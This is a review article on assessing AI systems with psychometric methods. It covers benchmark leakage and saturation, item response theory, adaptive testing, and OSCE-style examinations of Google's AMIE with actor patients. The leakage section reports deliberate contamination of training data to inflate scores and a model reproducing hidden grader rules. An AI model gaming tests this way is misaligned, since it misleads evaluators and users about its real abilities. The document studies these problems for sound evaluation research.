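# Practical, Observational, Situational and Interactive Assessment of AI Systems

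## Constructs, assessment formats and the proposal to use them on AI

Researchers usually measure an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks given to every system and scored by counting correct answers. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has more than a century of practice with human test takers and includes many other kinds of test. Medical schools watch students examine patients. Employers give applicants a sample of the work and grade the result, or describe an awkward situation at work and ask what the applicant would do. Some psychologists and computer scientists now propose to assess AI systems in these ways too, especially large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

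### The basic terms

A construct is a property that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from behavior. Spatial reasoning is one example. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists three tasks that require it: finding the way in a new environment, recognizing a rotated shape and drawing up the blueprint of an engine. A good measurement of spatial reasoning should therefore help predict performance on an untried task that also requires it. Applying the term to a machine need not imply that the machine has a mind. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, uses it for regular patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about an underlying psychological state. In this sense, calling a chatbot empathetic describes how it answers people in distress.

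A fixed test item is a question or task for which the tester sets the wording, order and scoring key in advance, regardless of what the test taker does. An example is a multiple-choice question about the right drug for an infection.

Reliability is how consistent scores are when tasks, raters or occasions change. If two examiners watch the same consultation and one gives it nine out of ten and the other four, the score is unreliable. Psychometricians check reliability by giving the same test twice, comparing the items within a test, comparing two equivalent versions of it, or comparing raters. When people take a test, testers attribute low reliability mainly to the test, because they assume that a person's traits are fairly stable. Ye and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for LLMs, whose output varies with context and random sampling, so an inconsistent score may come from the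 test, the model or both. Different reliability checks can also disagree. LLMs often show high internal consistency on closed-choice personality questionnaires (a Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of agreement among items, above 0.8), yet rewording the prompt can shift their scores.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. A numerical reasoning test written in difficult English may partly measure language proficiency, even if its scores are consistent. One way to assess validity is to check whether scores predict something outside the test. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that chatbots that understand emotion better should get better user reviews.

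Maximum performance is what test takers can do when trying their best, and typical performance is what they usually do. A clerk may be courteous for ten minutes while a supervisor watches and curt for the rest of the week. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, studied 138 people on an internet-search task and found that their motivation rose significantly under the maximum-performance condition. Testers can't simply assume that an LLM makes more or less effort, but the wording of the prompt raises a similar problem. Wang and colleagues ask whether testers should write prompts as ordinary users do or tune them until the system does as well as it can, but leave the question open. A score from tuned prompts gives some information about maximum performance but may be a poor guide to what users will usually get.

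### The four elements of a format

An assessment format combines a task, a way of presenting it, a permitted response and a scoring method. The idea of breaking tests into components comes from personnel selection. In *The effects of predictor method factors on selection outcomes*, Lievens and Sackett (2017) objected that researchers compared whole procedures, such as interviews and written tests, and so could not tell which component caused a difference in results. They separated seven components: the medium of the material, how much context it gives, how consistently it is presented, the form of the response, how consistently the response is scored, the source of the information (the candidate's own behavior, self-reports or other people's reports) and the instructions.

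The four elements are a coarser version of that list. Context and instructions belong to the task. Presentation includes the medium and, more importantly here, how consistent the material is. Lievens and Sackett distinguish three levels of consistency. Fixed material is the same for everyone and comes in the same order. With adaptive material, the tester plans the main questions, but the follow-ups depend on the replies. Free material has almost no plan, as in an unstructured interview. Responses range from ticking a box to talking with someone face to face. They can be scored automatically with a key, by trained raters using a shared rubric (a written list of criteria), or by an examiner's unaided impression.

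For human candidates, loosening these elements measurably weakens the assessment. In one meta-analysis that Lievens and Sackett cite, interviews with little standardization had a validity of .20 for predicting job performance (15 estimates, 7,308 people), compared with .57 for highly standardized ones (27 estimates, 4,358 people). In most interview research, the questions and the scoring vary together, so the gap cannot be attributed to either one alone. Another meta-analysis found closed questions more reliable than questions that candidates answer in their own words.

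Some changes of format improve prediction, though the gains seem confined to certain constructs. Tests of interpersonal judgment predicted job performance better when candidates watched the situations on video than when they read them (.47 against .27), but the video figure rests on only two estimates and 437 people. Open responses also improved prediction only for interpersonal constructs. In assessment centers, where candidates work through simulated job exercises, telling candidates which constructs the assessors were measuring lowered validity to .08, compared with .24 for candidates who did not know. The usual explanation is that candidates who are told learn what they ought to do, so the assessors no longer see what they would have chosen. All of these figures describe people, and an AI system might respond quite differently to the same changes.

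The formats differ in which elements they release from the tester's control.

| Format | Task | Presentation | Response | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test item | A question with a known answer | The same for all | An option or a short answer | A key |
| Practical assessment | The activity itself, under set conditions | A brief and materials, sometimes with live participants | A whole performance or product | Raters with a rubric |
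| Situational judgment test | A realistic situation that calls for a decision | Usually the same for all | A choice, a ranking or free advice | A key built on expert judgment, or a rubric |
| Interactive assessment | A goal, topic or role | Depends on what the test taker has just done | Open, over many turns | A rubric or a check of the outcome |
| Observational assessment | Whatever people bring in ordinary use | Whatever happens | Ordinary behavior | A coding scheme |

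In a practical assessment, test takers respond in their own way, and the scoring has to allow for this because no key can list every acceptable way to conduct a consultation. Situational judgment tests are much more constrained. The material is normally fixed, and often the answer options are too. The task is still open because several options may be defensible, so the key has to come from what experts prefer. In an interactive assessment, the presentation is not fixed, so two test takers who begin with the same sentence may soon face different problems. In observation, the assessor does not set the task and controls only the choice of records and the rules for coding them.

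### "Dr. A.I." and the medical licensing model

The clearest statement of the proposal to use these formats on AI comes from medicine. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary medical practice hiring a junior doctor. One shortlisted candidate, Dr. Alex Ivy, or Dr. A.I., has excellent results in the United States Medical Licensing Examination, but the practice still has to decide whether this candidate can do the job. Clinics will face the same decision about general-purpose AI systems for medicine, and much of the evidence available to them consists of scores on licensing examination questions.

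Medical students in the United Kingdom must pass the Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA) before they can join the medical register. *Taking the MLA*, a guide for students from the regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), describes its two parts. The applied knowledge test is an on-screen multiple-choice exam. It has two papers of 100 items each, according to the Medical Schools Council's *The AKT FAQs for UK medical students* (2023), and it tests the use of knowledge more than the recall of facts. Each medical school sets and runs the second part, the clinical and professional skills assessment, under the GMC's requirements. One version of it is the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a series of timed clinical encounters, usually with actors as patients. An AI system that scores highly on licensing questions has in effect taken only the applied knowledge test.

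For a human student the omission might matter less. A doctor who does well in examinations tends to do well at medical tasks outside them, but an AI system with the same score can make mistakes that no such doctor would make, according to *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025), a summary from Cambridge Judge Business School, where Sun works. Sun and colleagues use the example of GPT-4, which reached a passing score on Japan's national medical licensing examinations. The total score did not reveal that LLMs in the same research sometimes chose options that a doctor in Japan must never choose, such as euthanasia.

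They propose instead to decide first which properties, or constructs, safe practice requires, and then pick a format that can measure each. Constructs can come from data. One analysis of LLM scores on 27 cognitive tasks found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) accounted for 82% of the variance. But other analyses of benchmark scores have found a single general factor, and Ye and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to different choices of models and benchmarks. Constructs can also come from experts, as when the developers of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, built rating scales from accepted good practice in talking to patients.

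Sun and colleagues' central claim is that practical, observational, situational and interactive assessments suit constructs that current benchmarks do not cover, such as empathy, because these formats are more flexible than benchmarks in both which tasks a test taker encounters and how it encounters them. A medical knowledge examination can hardly measure empathy, but a tester could have a chatbot talk with an actor who plays someone with tragic news. A rater who had followed the conversation could mark a joke as a failure there, even though the same joke might pass as kindness among friends in low spirits.

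The article argues for this but reports no experiment. Its example, empathy, is a favorable one because Lievens and Sackett found that richer formats improved prediction for interpersonal constructs. Their review gives much less reason to expect a gain for constructs such as knowledge of drug doses. It also suggests that flexible presentation will reduce reliability somewhat. Sun and colleagues ask testers to report agreement between raters, but this addresses only part of the problem, because two raters may agree perfectly about a conversation that would have gone differently with another actor.

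The proposal is to keep benchmarks but improve them with psychometric methods, such as item response theory, which models the difficulty of each question, and to use the newer formats to cover what benchmarks still miss. One caveat in the proposal is that constructs developed for people may not map fully onto AI. The practical aim is to decide where doctors should spend their attention. A clinic would reject a system's output on the kinds of cases where an assessment predicts it will probably fail, accept the output where success is clear, and have a human check the borderline cases. This requires scores that predict performance on individual cases, which is much harder than ranking systems by their averages.

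### Another way to divide the formats

Ye and colleagues divide the field differently, into structured tests, open-ended conversations and agentic simulations. Structured tests have set instructions, questions and response formats. In open-ended conversations the model answers in free text, such as advice to a user that reveals which values the model favors. Agentic simulations give the model a role in a detailed scenario, and researchers examine its decisions. In one of them, SOTOPIA, LLM agents interact in open-ended social situations.

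The two schemes agree at the extremes, where structured tests consist largely of fixed items and a simulation such as SOTOPIA is plainly interactive, but they divide the tests in between differently. The open-ended conversations in the review typically last a single turn, so the system can answer freely but the prompt is as fixed as an examination question. Despite the name, most would not count as interactive assessment. Ye and colleagues put situational tests in more than one category, listing choices between options in a short scenario under structured tests but some studies of moral dilemmas and everyday vignettes under agentic simulations. Their scheme has no category for observation of ordinary use or for the practical examination with a human actor. They divide tests by how much structure each has, whereas Sun and colleagues based their categories on the ways psychologists already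 assess people's skills and behavior, so their scheme includes a clinical examination.

Both groups expect the looser formats to come closer to real use, but Ye and colleagues add that these formats are harder to standardize, score and reproduce. They also report that the values a model expresses in forced-choice tests often differ from those it shows in interactions with users. The choice of format can therefore change the finding, although the difference alone does not show which result is the better measurement.

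### Where a study belongs

Real assessments mix the categories. An OSCE is practical because the candidate carries out the consultation, and interactive because the patient's next remark depends on the candidate's last one. A study can be classified by applying the following criteria in order. If nobody set the task, the study is observational. If the test taker only states what it would do or advise in a described situation, the study is situational. If the test taker is graded on carrying out a recognized professional activity, the study is practical, even when an actor or a client responds. If none of these applies and what the test taker sees next depends on what it has just done, the study is interactive. An OSCE therefore counts as practical, and a test in which one model improvises questions to draw out the habits of another counts as interactive. A single prompt with a free-text answer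 may fit none of these categories, and is then a fixed test item with an open response.

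## What fixed test items leave unmeasured

Better questions would address many of the complaints about benchmarks. Critics point out that test items leak into training data, the best systems all reach similar scores, easy and hard questions count equally, and developers often don't define clearly what they are measuring. Even a perfect set of questions would have other limits. Nobody responds to what the test taker says, the problem is fully laid out in advance, the answer key allows for only one answer, and the questions show what a system can do more than what it usually does. The case for other assessment formats rests mainly on these remaining limits, so it matters how many problems better questions can fix.

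### Leaked items

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that benchmark questions get into training data. Developers collect web text that happens to include the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They also tune models on question-and-answer sets that resemble the benchmark. Some include the questions on purpose to raise the score. A system trained on a question may then recall the answer without having the ability that the question should measure.

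*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures such leaks in four base models, which are language models not yet tuned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out another test question that was not in its input, complete with any answer options and the reference answer. The models differed greatly across 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

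When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the ERNIE model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The DeepSeek model lost 1.5 points. The correction is rough because it penalizes models for leaked items they could have solved unaided, and it misses items that a model had trained on in paraphrased form, since the matching rule ignores paraphrases.

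Leaks also affect tasks unlike exams, although *Beyond Benchmarks* expects formats without standard answers to be less affected. The researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on computer tasks with hidden automatic checks. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of Bach and specifies no vocal ranges, but when asked to list its instructions, the model gave the four ranges that the hidden check uses. An LLM judge found that the model gave at least one such unstated rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3. Psychological questionnaires have the same problem. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used questionnaires and found that LLMs could recall the items and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

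### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the highest score any system has reached and too close together for the benchmark to distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. They converted this ratio, R, into a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 at 0.9 or more.

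That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions. With an effective size of 100, the standard error of the gap is about 4.4 percentage points and the index is 0.82, which is high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

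Some popular safeguards against saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only four private benchmarks. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than the 28 with closed answers, so testers can't rely on open-ended answers to keep a test useful for longer. Benchmarks curated by experts did seem less saturated than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks also scored lower on the saturation index, partly because having more questions lowers the index for any given gap. The obvious fix is to add harder questions, and enough of them to detect small differences.

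### Vague constructs

A fresh, difficult item can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed the validity of 445 LLM benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 2,189, an LLM screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

Most of the reviewed articles (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The most common scoring method was exact matching against an answer key, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used at least in part and 40.7% used exclusively. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review's own coding has reliability problems. Two reviewers coded each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged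 .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

The effects of loose definitions are visible in benchmark scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks of the same construct should rank models in a similar order, but benchmarks that shared a safety label often did not, while capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as those with the same label. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In some cases, a shared format affected agreement more than a shared construct did. The study left out multi-turn tasks, so its results don't show whether conversational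 tests have the same problems.

Clearer definitions would let developers write separate items for each component of a construct, but experts may not agree on the definitions. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where participants walked to different parts of a room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. The exercise revealed almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system.

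### Exam questions and hospital records

The most direct test of a medical benchmark is whether it predicts performance on real cases. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. They matched each question to ten patient cases from a large academic medical center. In each case, the correct drug or diagnosis appeared in the assessment and plan section of the physician's note. The last column below shows how often a model was right on a patient case when it had answered the matching exam question correctly.

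| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Patient cases, if right on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

If a correct exam answer perfectly predicted success on the matching patients, the last column would be 100%. It is only 1 to 14 percentage points higher than the column before it, so the prediction is weak. The correlation between the two accuracies across these seven models is about −0.06, or practically none, although Alaa and colleagues call the relationship modest. Seven models are too few to establish whether the accuracies are related. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which makes its low score hard to interpret. Two cases with the same correct answer may also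 differ in other ways.

The exam and the hospital notes differed in at least two ways that could explain the gap. MedQA offers answer options, which a doctor does not get, and all the models did worse as the researchers added options. The notes also contained far more medical concepts than the exam vignettes, whose writers include only what the answer requires. Wang, Ma and Yu (2026) report a similar disconnect from clinical practice in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, their review of medical benchmarks.

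This is strong evidence against treating MedQA as a measure of clinical ability, but weaker evidence against fixed items in general. The hospital cases were also fixed items, each pairing a note with an answer key taken from a real decision. A developer could build a benchmark from such notes without answer options. Alaa and colleagues defend benchmarks, and propose that hospitals check public ones against their own records and publish the results without sharing patient data. They add that simulated conversations are also constructed tests, so their validity has to be shown too.

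### Repairing benchmarks with item response theory

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that psychometrics already has tools for most of these problems. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the case at length. Human examinations also suffer from leaked, faulty and uninformative questions, and testers have spent decades learning to cope with them. Their main tool is item response theory, which estimates the properties of each question along with the ability of each test taker. A common version is:

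P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Testers estimate a and b from the answers of many models, and can then use those values to estimate the ability of a new model.

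For example, a model with an ability of 1 might face two items that both have a discrimination of 1.5. The easy item has a difficulty of −1, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × 2)), or about 0.95. The hard item has a difficulty of 2, so the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or about 0.18. A plain percentage score does not account for this difference, but the formula does, so testers can use it to compare models that answered different questions.

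The estimates also reveal bad items. A negative discrimination means that better models are less likely to give the keyed answer, which often points to an error in the key. Some versions of the formula add a guessing parameter, the chance that a system of very low ability gets the item right. An unusually high value may mean the item has leaked, and *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found many such values in its analysis of 11 benchmarks.

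The same analysis found too few hard questions. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the top models' abilities were well above 3.0. By the formula above, a model with an ability of 3 would correctly answer an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1 88% of the time.

### Choosing the next item

Computerized adaptive testing uses these estimates to choose questions during the test. A question is most useful when its outcome is uncertain. Fisher information, the usual measure of this usefulness, equals a² × P × (1 − P) for the formula above and peaks where difficulty equals ability. The table adds a medium item to the two in the example and uses an illustrative shift of 0.6 in the ability estimate after an answer.

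| Item | Difficulty | Information at ability 1.0 | After a right answer (1.6) | After a wrong answer (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.56 | already used | already used |
| Hard | 2 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The test gives the medium item first, then the hard one if the model succeeds and the easy one if it fails.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system of this kind called ATLAS, with data from more than 3,000 models. It starts with an ability estimate of zero and updates it after each answer. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type. It stops when the standard error is small enough, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 items, 41 items gave ability estimates that differed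 from the full-benchmark estimates by 0.157 on average, on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3. Ranking models by ability instead of accuracy moved 23–31% of them by more than ten places.

Agreement with the full benchmark only shows that the short test works as well as the long one. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used a stricter check, predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its scores on another that targets the same capability. They followed six models through training. With ten items per benchmark, the predictions were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing items. This is a gain in validity, but the second benchmark also consists of fixed items. Neither study tested whether the ability score predicts how a model performs with a patient or a client.

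Adaptive testing also has drawbacks. It usually needs a bank of items with known difficulties, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new benchmarks may not have one. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that the chosen items may no longer represent the whole benchmark. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety benchmarks. Unrepresentative items could be a serious problem in medicine, because a test that stops once it has a precise average might never reach the one question on which a model recommends something a doctor must never do.

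### Writing new items automatically

Automatic item generation is the main response to leaked test items. In its simplest form, a program changes the numbers in a word problem. More ambitious versions also try to control difficulty, so that testers can replace a leaked item without first collecting answers from many models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, used the answers of 172 LLMs to questions from 22 datasets. They trained one model to predict a question's difficulty from its text and another to write questions at a requested difficulty. Training rewarded the second model more the closer its question's predicted difficulty came to the target, so prediction errors carry over into the new items.

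*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) presents BENCHFILL, a method that finds gaps in difficulty between neighboring test items and fills them by having an LLM rewrite existing items of similar difficulty. The rewritten items are meant to have a difficulty near the midpoint of the gap.

New items can reveal scores that rest on familiarity. The work on leaks also included a test that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones. Some of that drop could reflect harder tasks, but it fits the other signs of overfitting. Generating new items doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers can generate questions too. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (2025) warns that public LLMs, given only openly available exam materials, can closely imitate a confidential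 exam. Developers could train a model on thousands of such imitations without seeing a real item.

### What good items still leave out

Even if all these repairs succeed, each item is still a question with a key. This is true even of an adaptive test, whose items are not strictly fixed because their order depends on the answers. Only whether an answer is marked right or wrong affects what comes next. If two models with the same record so far both missed a question about chest pain, one by choosing a reasonable second-best drug and the other by choosing a lethal dose, the test would give both a zero and the same ability estimate. A third model that asked whether the patient was pregnant before prescribing anything would get no reply and also score zero.

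Some constructs exist only in an exchange. They include empathy toward someone whose mood is changing, recovery from a misunderstanding, and firmness when a user objects to correct advice. A tester can partly measure these by supplying a written conversation and asking for the next reply. But the tester wrote the earlier turns, so the system never has to deal with the results of its own replies.

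Fixed test items also don't measure how well a system gathers information. A doctor has to decide what to ask, in what order and when to stop. Messier hospital notes would test whether a system can ignore irrelevant details, but not whether it would have asked about a symptom that nobody wrote down. Items can require the system to give the best next question, but this measures only whether it knows what to ask, not whether it can use the answers.

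The limit to one scored answer is easier to relax. Zhuang and colleagues point to versions of item response theory that handle graded and continuous scores, and 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used an LLM judge at least in part. A fixed prompt can therefore require an essay or a treatment plan. An answer key still can't measure professional judgment among several defensible options, or the quality of a long piece of work. Raters using a rubric might be able to, but much of the difficulty would then lie in the rating rather than in the items.

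Typical performance is the hardest to measure with fixed items. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the highest scores came from answers the model was unlikely to produce, so it could do the tasks but would probably fail them. Testers can detect this by asking the same fixed question many times. But an exam question also makes clear that someone wants a correct answer to a particular problem, so it gives little evidence about whether a system gives an unrequested warning, admits doubt when a confident reply would please the user, or stays careful through a long routine task. A high exam score need not mean that users get good help.

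## Practical examinations with patient actors

Medical schools faced the problem of unasked questions long before AI developers did. Nagda, Lee and colleagues note in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) that written examinations do not reliably predict clinical competence. Schools therefore added practical examinations such as the OSCE, in which students have to question the patient. Google researchers have adapted the OSCE to compare AMIE, the company's diagnostic chatbot, with human clinicians, and to test a smaller model they trained to conduct psychiatric interviews.

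### From scenario pack to score

Students in an OSCE move through a series of timed stations. *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback* (Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues, 2025) sorts the stations into four types: examining a patient, carrying out a procedure such as drawing blood, communicating, and interpreting data such as X-rays. Each station has a patient profile, a task description for the student and a checklist for the examiner. Chatbots can't carry out physical procedures, so the AI versions are consultations, sometimes with physical checks that patients perform on themselves.

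The scenario pack serves as the actor's script. In a pack that Nagda and colleagues published in full, the patient is Maria Lopez, a 38-year-old office administrator who has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for a week. Without being asked, the actor mentions the ache and the nausea and says that eating seems to make the pain worse. The actor reveals other facts only if the candidate asks, including that Maria has taken ibuprofen almost daily for two weeks for a sore knee and has seen no blood in her stools. The actor should also sound slightly tired and, when asked where it hurts, point just below the breastbone. Maria is worried about an ulcer or cancer. The probable diagnosis is gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

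After the encounter, the candidate fills in a questionnaire, ranking three to ten possible diagnoses and proposing tests, treatment and follow-up. The examiner can then grade both the conversation and the candidate's written conclusions.

The grading combines general rating scales with a case-specific checklist. The scales are the same for every case and cover qualities such as clarity and empathy. Many of the scales come from PACES, a practical examination of the Royal College of Physicians. The checklist has 20 points, and the examiner can give full, half or no credit for each criterion.

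| Part of the checklist | Points | A criterion from the gastritis case |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | 6 | Reviews medication, especially anti-inflammatory painkillers |
| Perception and examination | 4 | Notes correctly where the patient points |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 4 | Recognizes likely gastritis, possibly from the painkillers |
| Treatment | 4 | Stops or reduces the painkiller and switches to a safer one |
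| Communication | 2 | Explains the probable cause clearly |

Candidates lose points on the checklist if they never ask about medication, even if they are charming, and should lose points on the general scales if they ask everything but do so as if interrogating the patient.

### AMIE and physicians on video

In Nagda and colleagues' August 2026 study, 15 professional actors played 100 scenarios. AMIE handled each scenario once by video call and once by text chat, and one of ten primary care physicians handled it by video call. These physicians averaged 4.5 years of experience after residency. Another 20 physicians, with about 15 years on average, evaluated the recordings, transcripts and questionnaires. The same evaluator graded all three consultations for a scenario, in random order, without being told which was which.

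AMIE runs on Google's Gemini models and has three components. One talks to the patient, another tracks possible diagnoses and what to ask next, and a third checks video and audio for signs such as a cough or a wince.

| Average score | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 87% | 76% |
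| Treatment | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Whole checklist | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 90% | 77% |

AMIE on video outscored the physicians on every part of the checklist, in consultations that lasted about nine minutes for both. Its lead in diagnosis was narrower when the correct answer only had to be among the top three (98% against 90%), and that difference was not significant. The diagnoses came from the questionnaire, for which AMIE wrote several drafts of its answers and combined them, so its diagnostic score reflects some reconsideration after the call.

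The widest gap was in physical examination. Evaluators scored AMIE at 72% and the physicians at 39% for guiding patients through maneuvers such as pressing on their own abdomen or moving a sore joint. The physicians often relied on questions instead, which Nagda and colleagues suggest reflects habits from the clinic, where a doctor examines the patient by hand. The checklist gives credit for these maneuvers, but Nagda and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how much they add to a diagnosis, given the time and effort they take.

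This explains only part of AMIE's lead. Perception and examination carry four of the 20 points in the gastritis case, and the same weights reproduce the overall averages in the table. With those weights, the two account for a little over a third of the lead. Without them, AMIE would have scored about 85% and the physicians about 74%.

### What text chat changes

On the same scenarios, with only the channel changed, AMIE scored 75% by text and 83% by video. About four fifths of the difference comes from perception and examination, since a system that only reads messages can't see where a patient points. Diagnosis is one of the main abilities the examination is supposed to measure, and AMIE's diagnoses were almost equally accurate in both channels, presumably because a patient can answer most of the relevant questions in writing.

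The text version averaged 30% for its use of live video, even though it had none. The lowest rating on that scale counts as 0%, so some evaluators seem to have given credit for something else, perhaps for asking about things a camera would have shown.

The channel also affects the comparison with humans. In a pilot with 20 other scenarios, AMIE and the physicians each consulted by text, audio and video, and an LLM judge graded the checklists. The physicians scored 56% by text, 67% by audio and 69% by video. AMIE scored 72%, 74% and 80%. Its lead was 17 points by text, 7 by audio and 11 by video, though twenty scenarios are too few to estimate these margins precisely. Earlier AMIE studies had physicians type to their patients, and Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that such studies may underestimate physicians, who are more used to the telephone or video.

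### Two views of empathy

The physician evaluators rated AMIE's empathy at 82% and the human physicians' at 71%, a significant difference. The actors, who had taken part in the conversations, gave 76% and 69%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.47).

Both results favor AMIE, and a nonsignificant difference does not show that AMIE and the physicians were equal, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The evaluators and actors disagreed more about the relationship with the patient. Evaluators scored AMIE higher for fostering one (80% against 69%). The actors slightly favored the physicians, rating them higher for building a partnership (74% against 66%) and for interest in the patient as a person (77% against 67%), although neither difference was significant.

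Whether the physician's or the actor's rating is the better measure of empathy depends on what empathy means here. If it is a set of visible behaviors, such as acknowledging Maria Lopez's fear of cancer and asking what worries her most, an experienced physician can judge it well from a recording. But if it includes whether the patient feels understood, the physician has to guess, and the actor is better placed to judge. The second meaning seems more important for a system that will talk to patients, so the actors' ratings deserve more weight. They are still a substitute for real patients' ratings, because an actor playing a frightened woman is not waiting to hear whether she has cancer.

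Interviews with seven of the actors help explain the mixed ratings. The actors described AMIE as consistently empathetic and unhurried, and said a physician's warmth could vary from day to day. But physicians remained their standard for human connection. They found AMIE's conversation stiff, and some wondered during its silences whether the call had dropped.

A separate automated test raises another doubt about AMIE's high empathy score. The researchers gave AMIE 500 short test cases, mostly with audio or video of a particular sign, and an LLM judge graded its responses. AMIE averaged only 29% on cases about the patient's emotional state and expressiveness. A system can say kind things without reading a face accurately, and the evaluators may have been rating mainly what it said. The gastritis script would not reveal this weakness because the patient states her worries aloud.

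### What actors cannot show

The examination can include only conditions that an actor can portray, and the study's scenarios left out skin diseases, children, pregnancy and intimate examinations. This selection can hide weaknesses. More than half of the 500 automated cases used videos of real patients, so they could include signs that nobody can act. On one of these, nystagmus (an involuntary eye movement), AMIE scored 3%. The selection also left out some signs on which AMIE did well, such as skin conditions, where it scored 75%. The 74% for perception and examination measures how well AMIE noticed signs acted by healthy people.

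Actors also describe their cases unusually well because they have studied them and know which facts matter. A sick person may forget a drug or not think it worth mentioning. Nagda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot instead of a physician. A script largely removes that effect, so tests with actors could overstate an AI system's performance. Google has also tried a text version of AMIE in a clinic with real patients, who had no script.

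### The rules for the human comparison group

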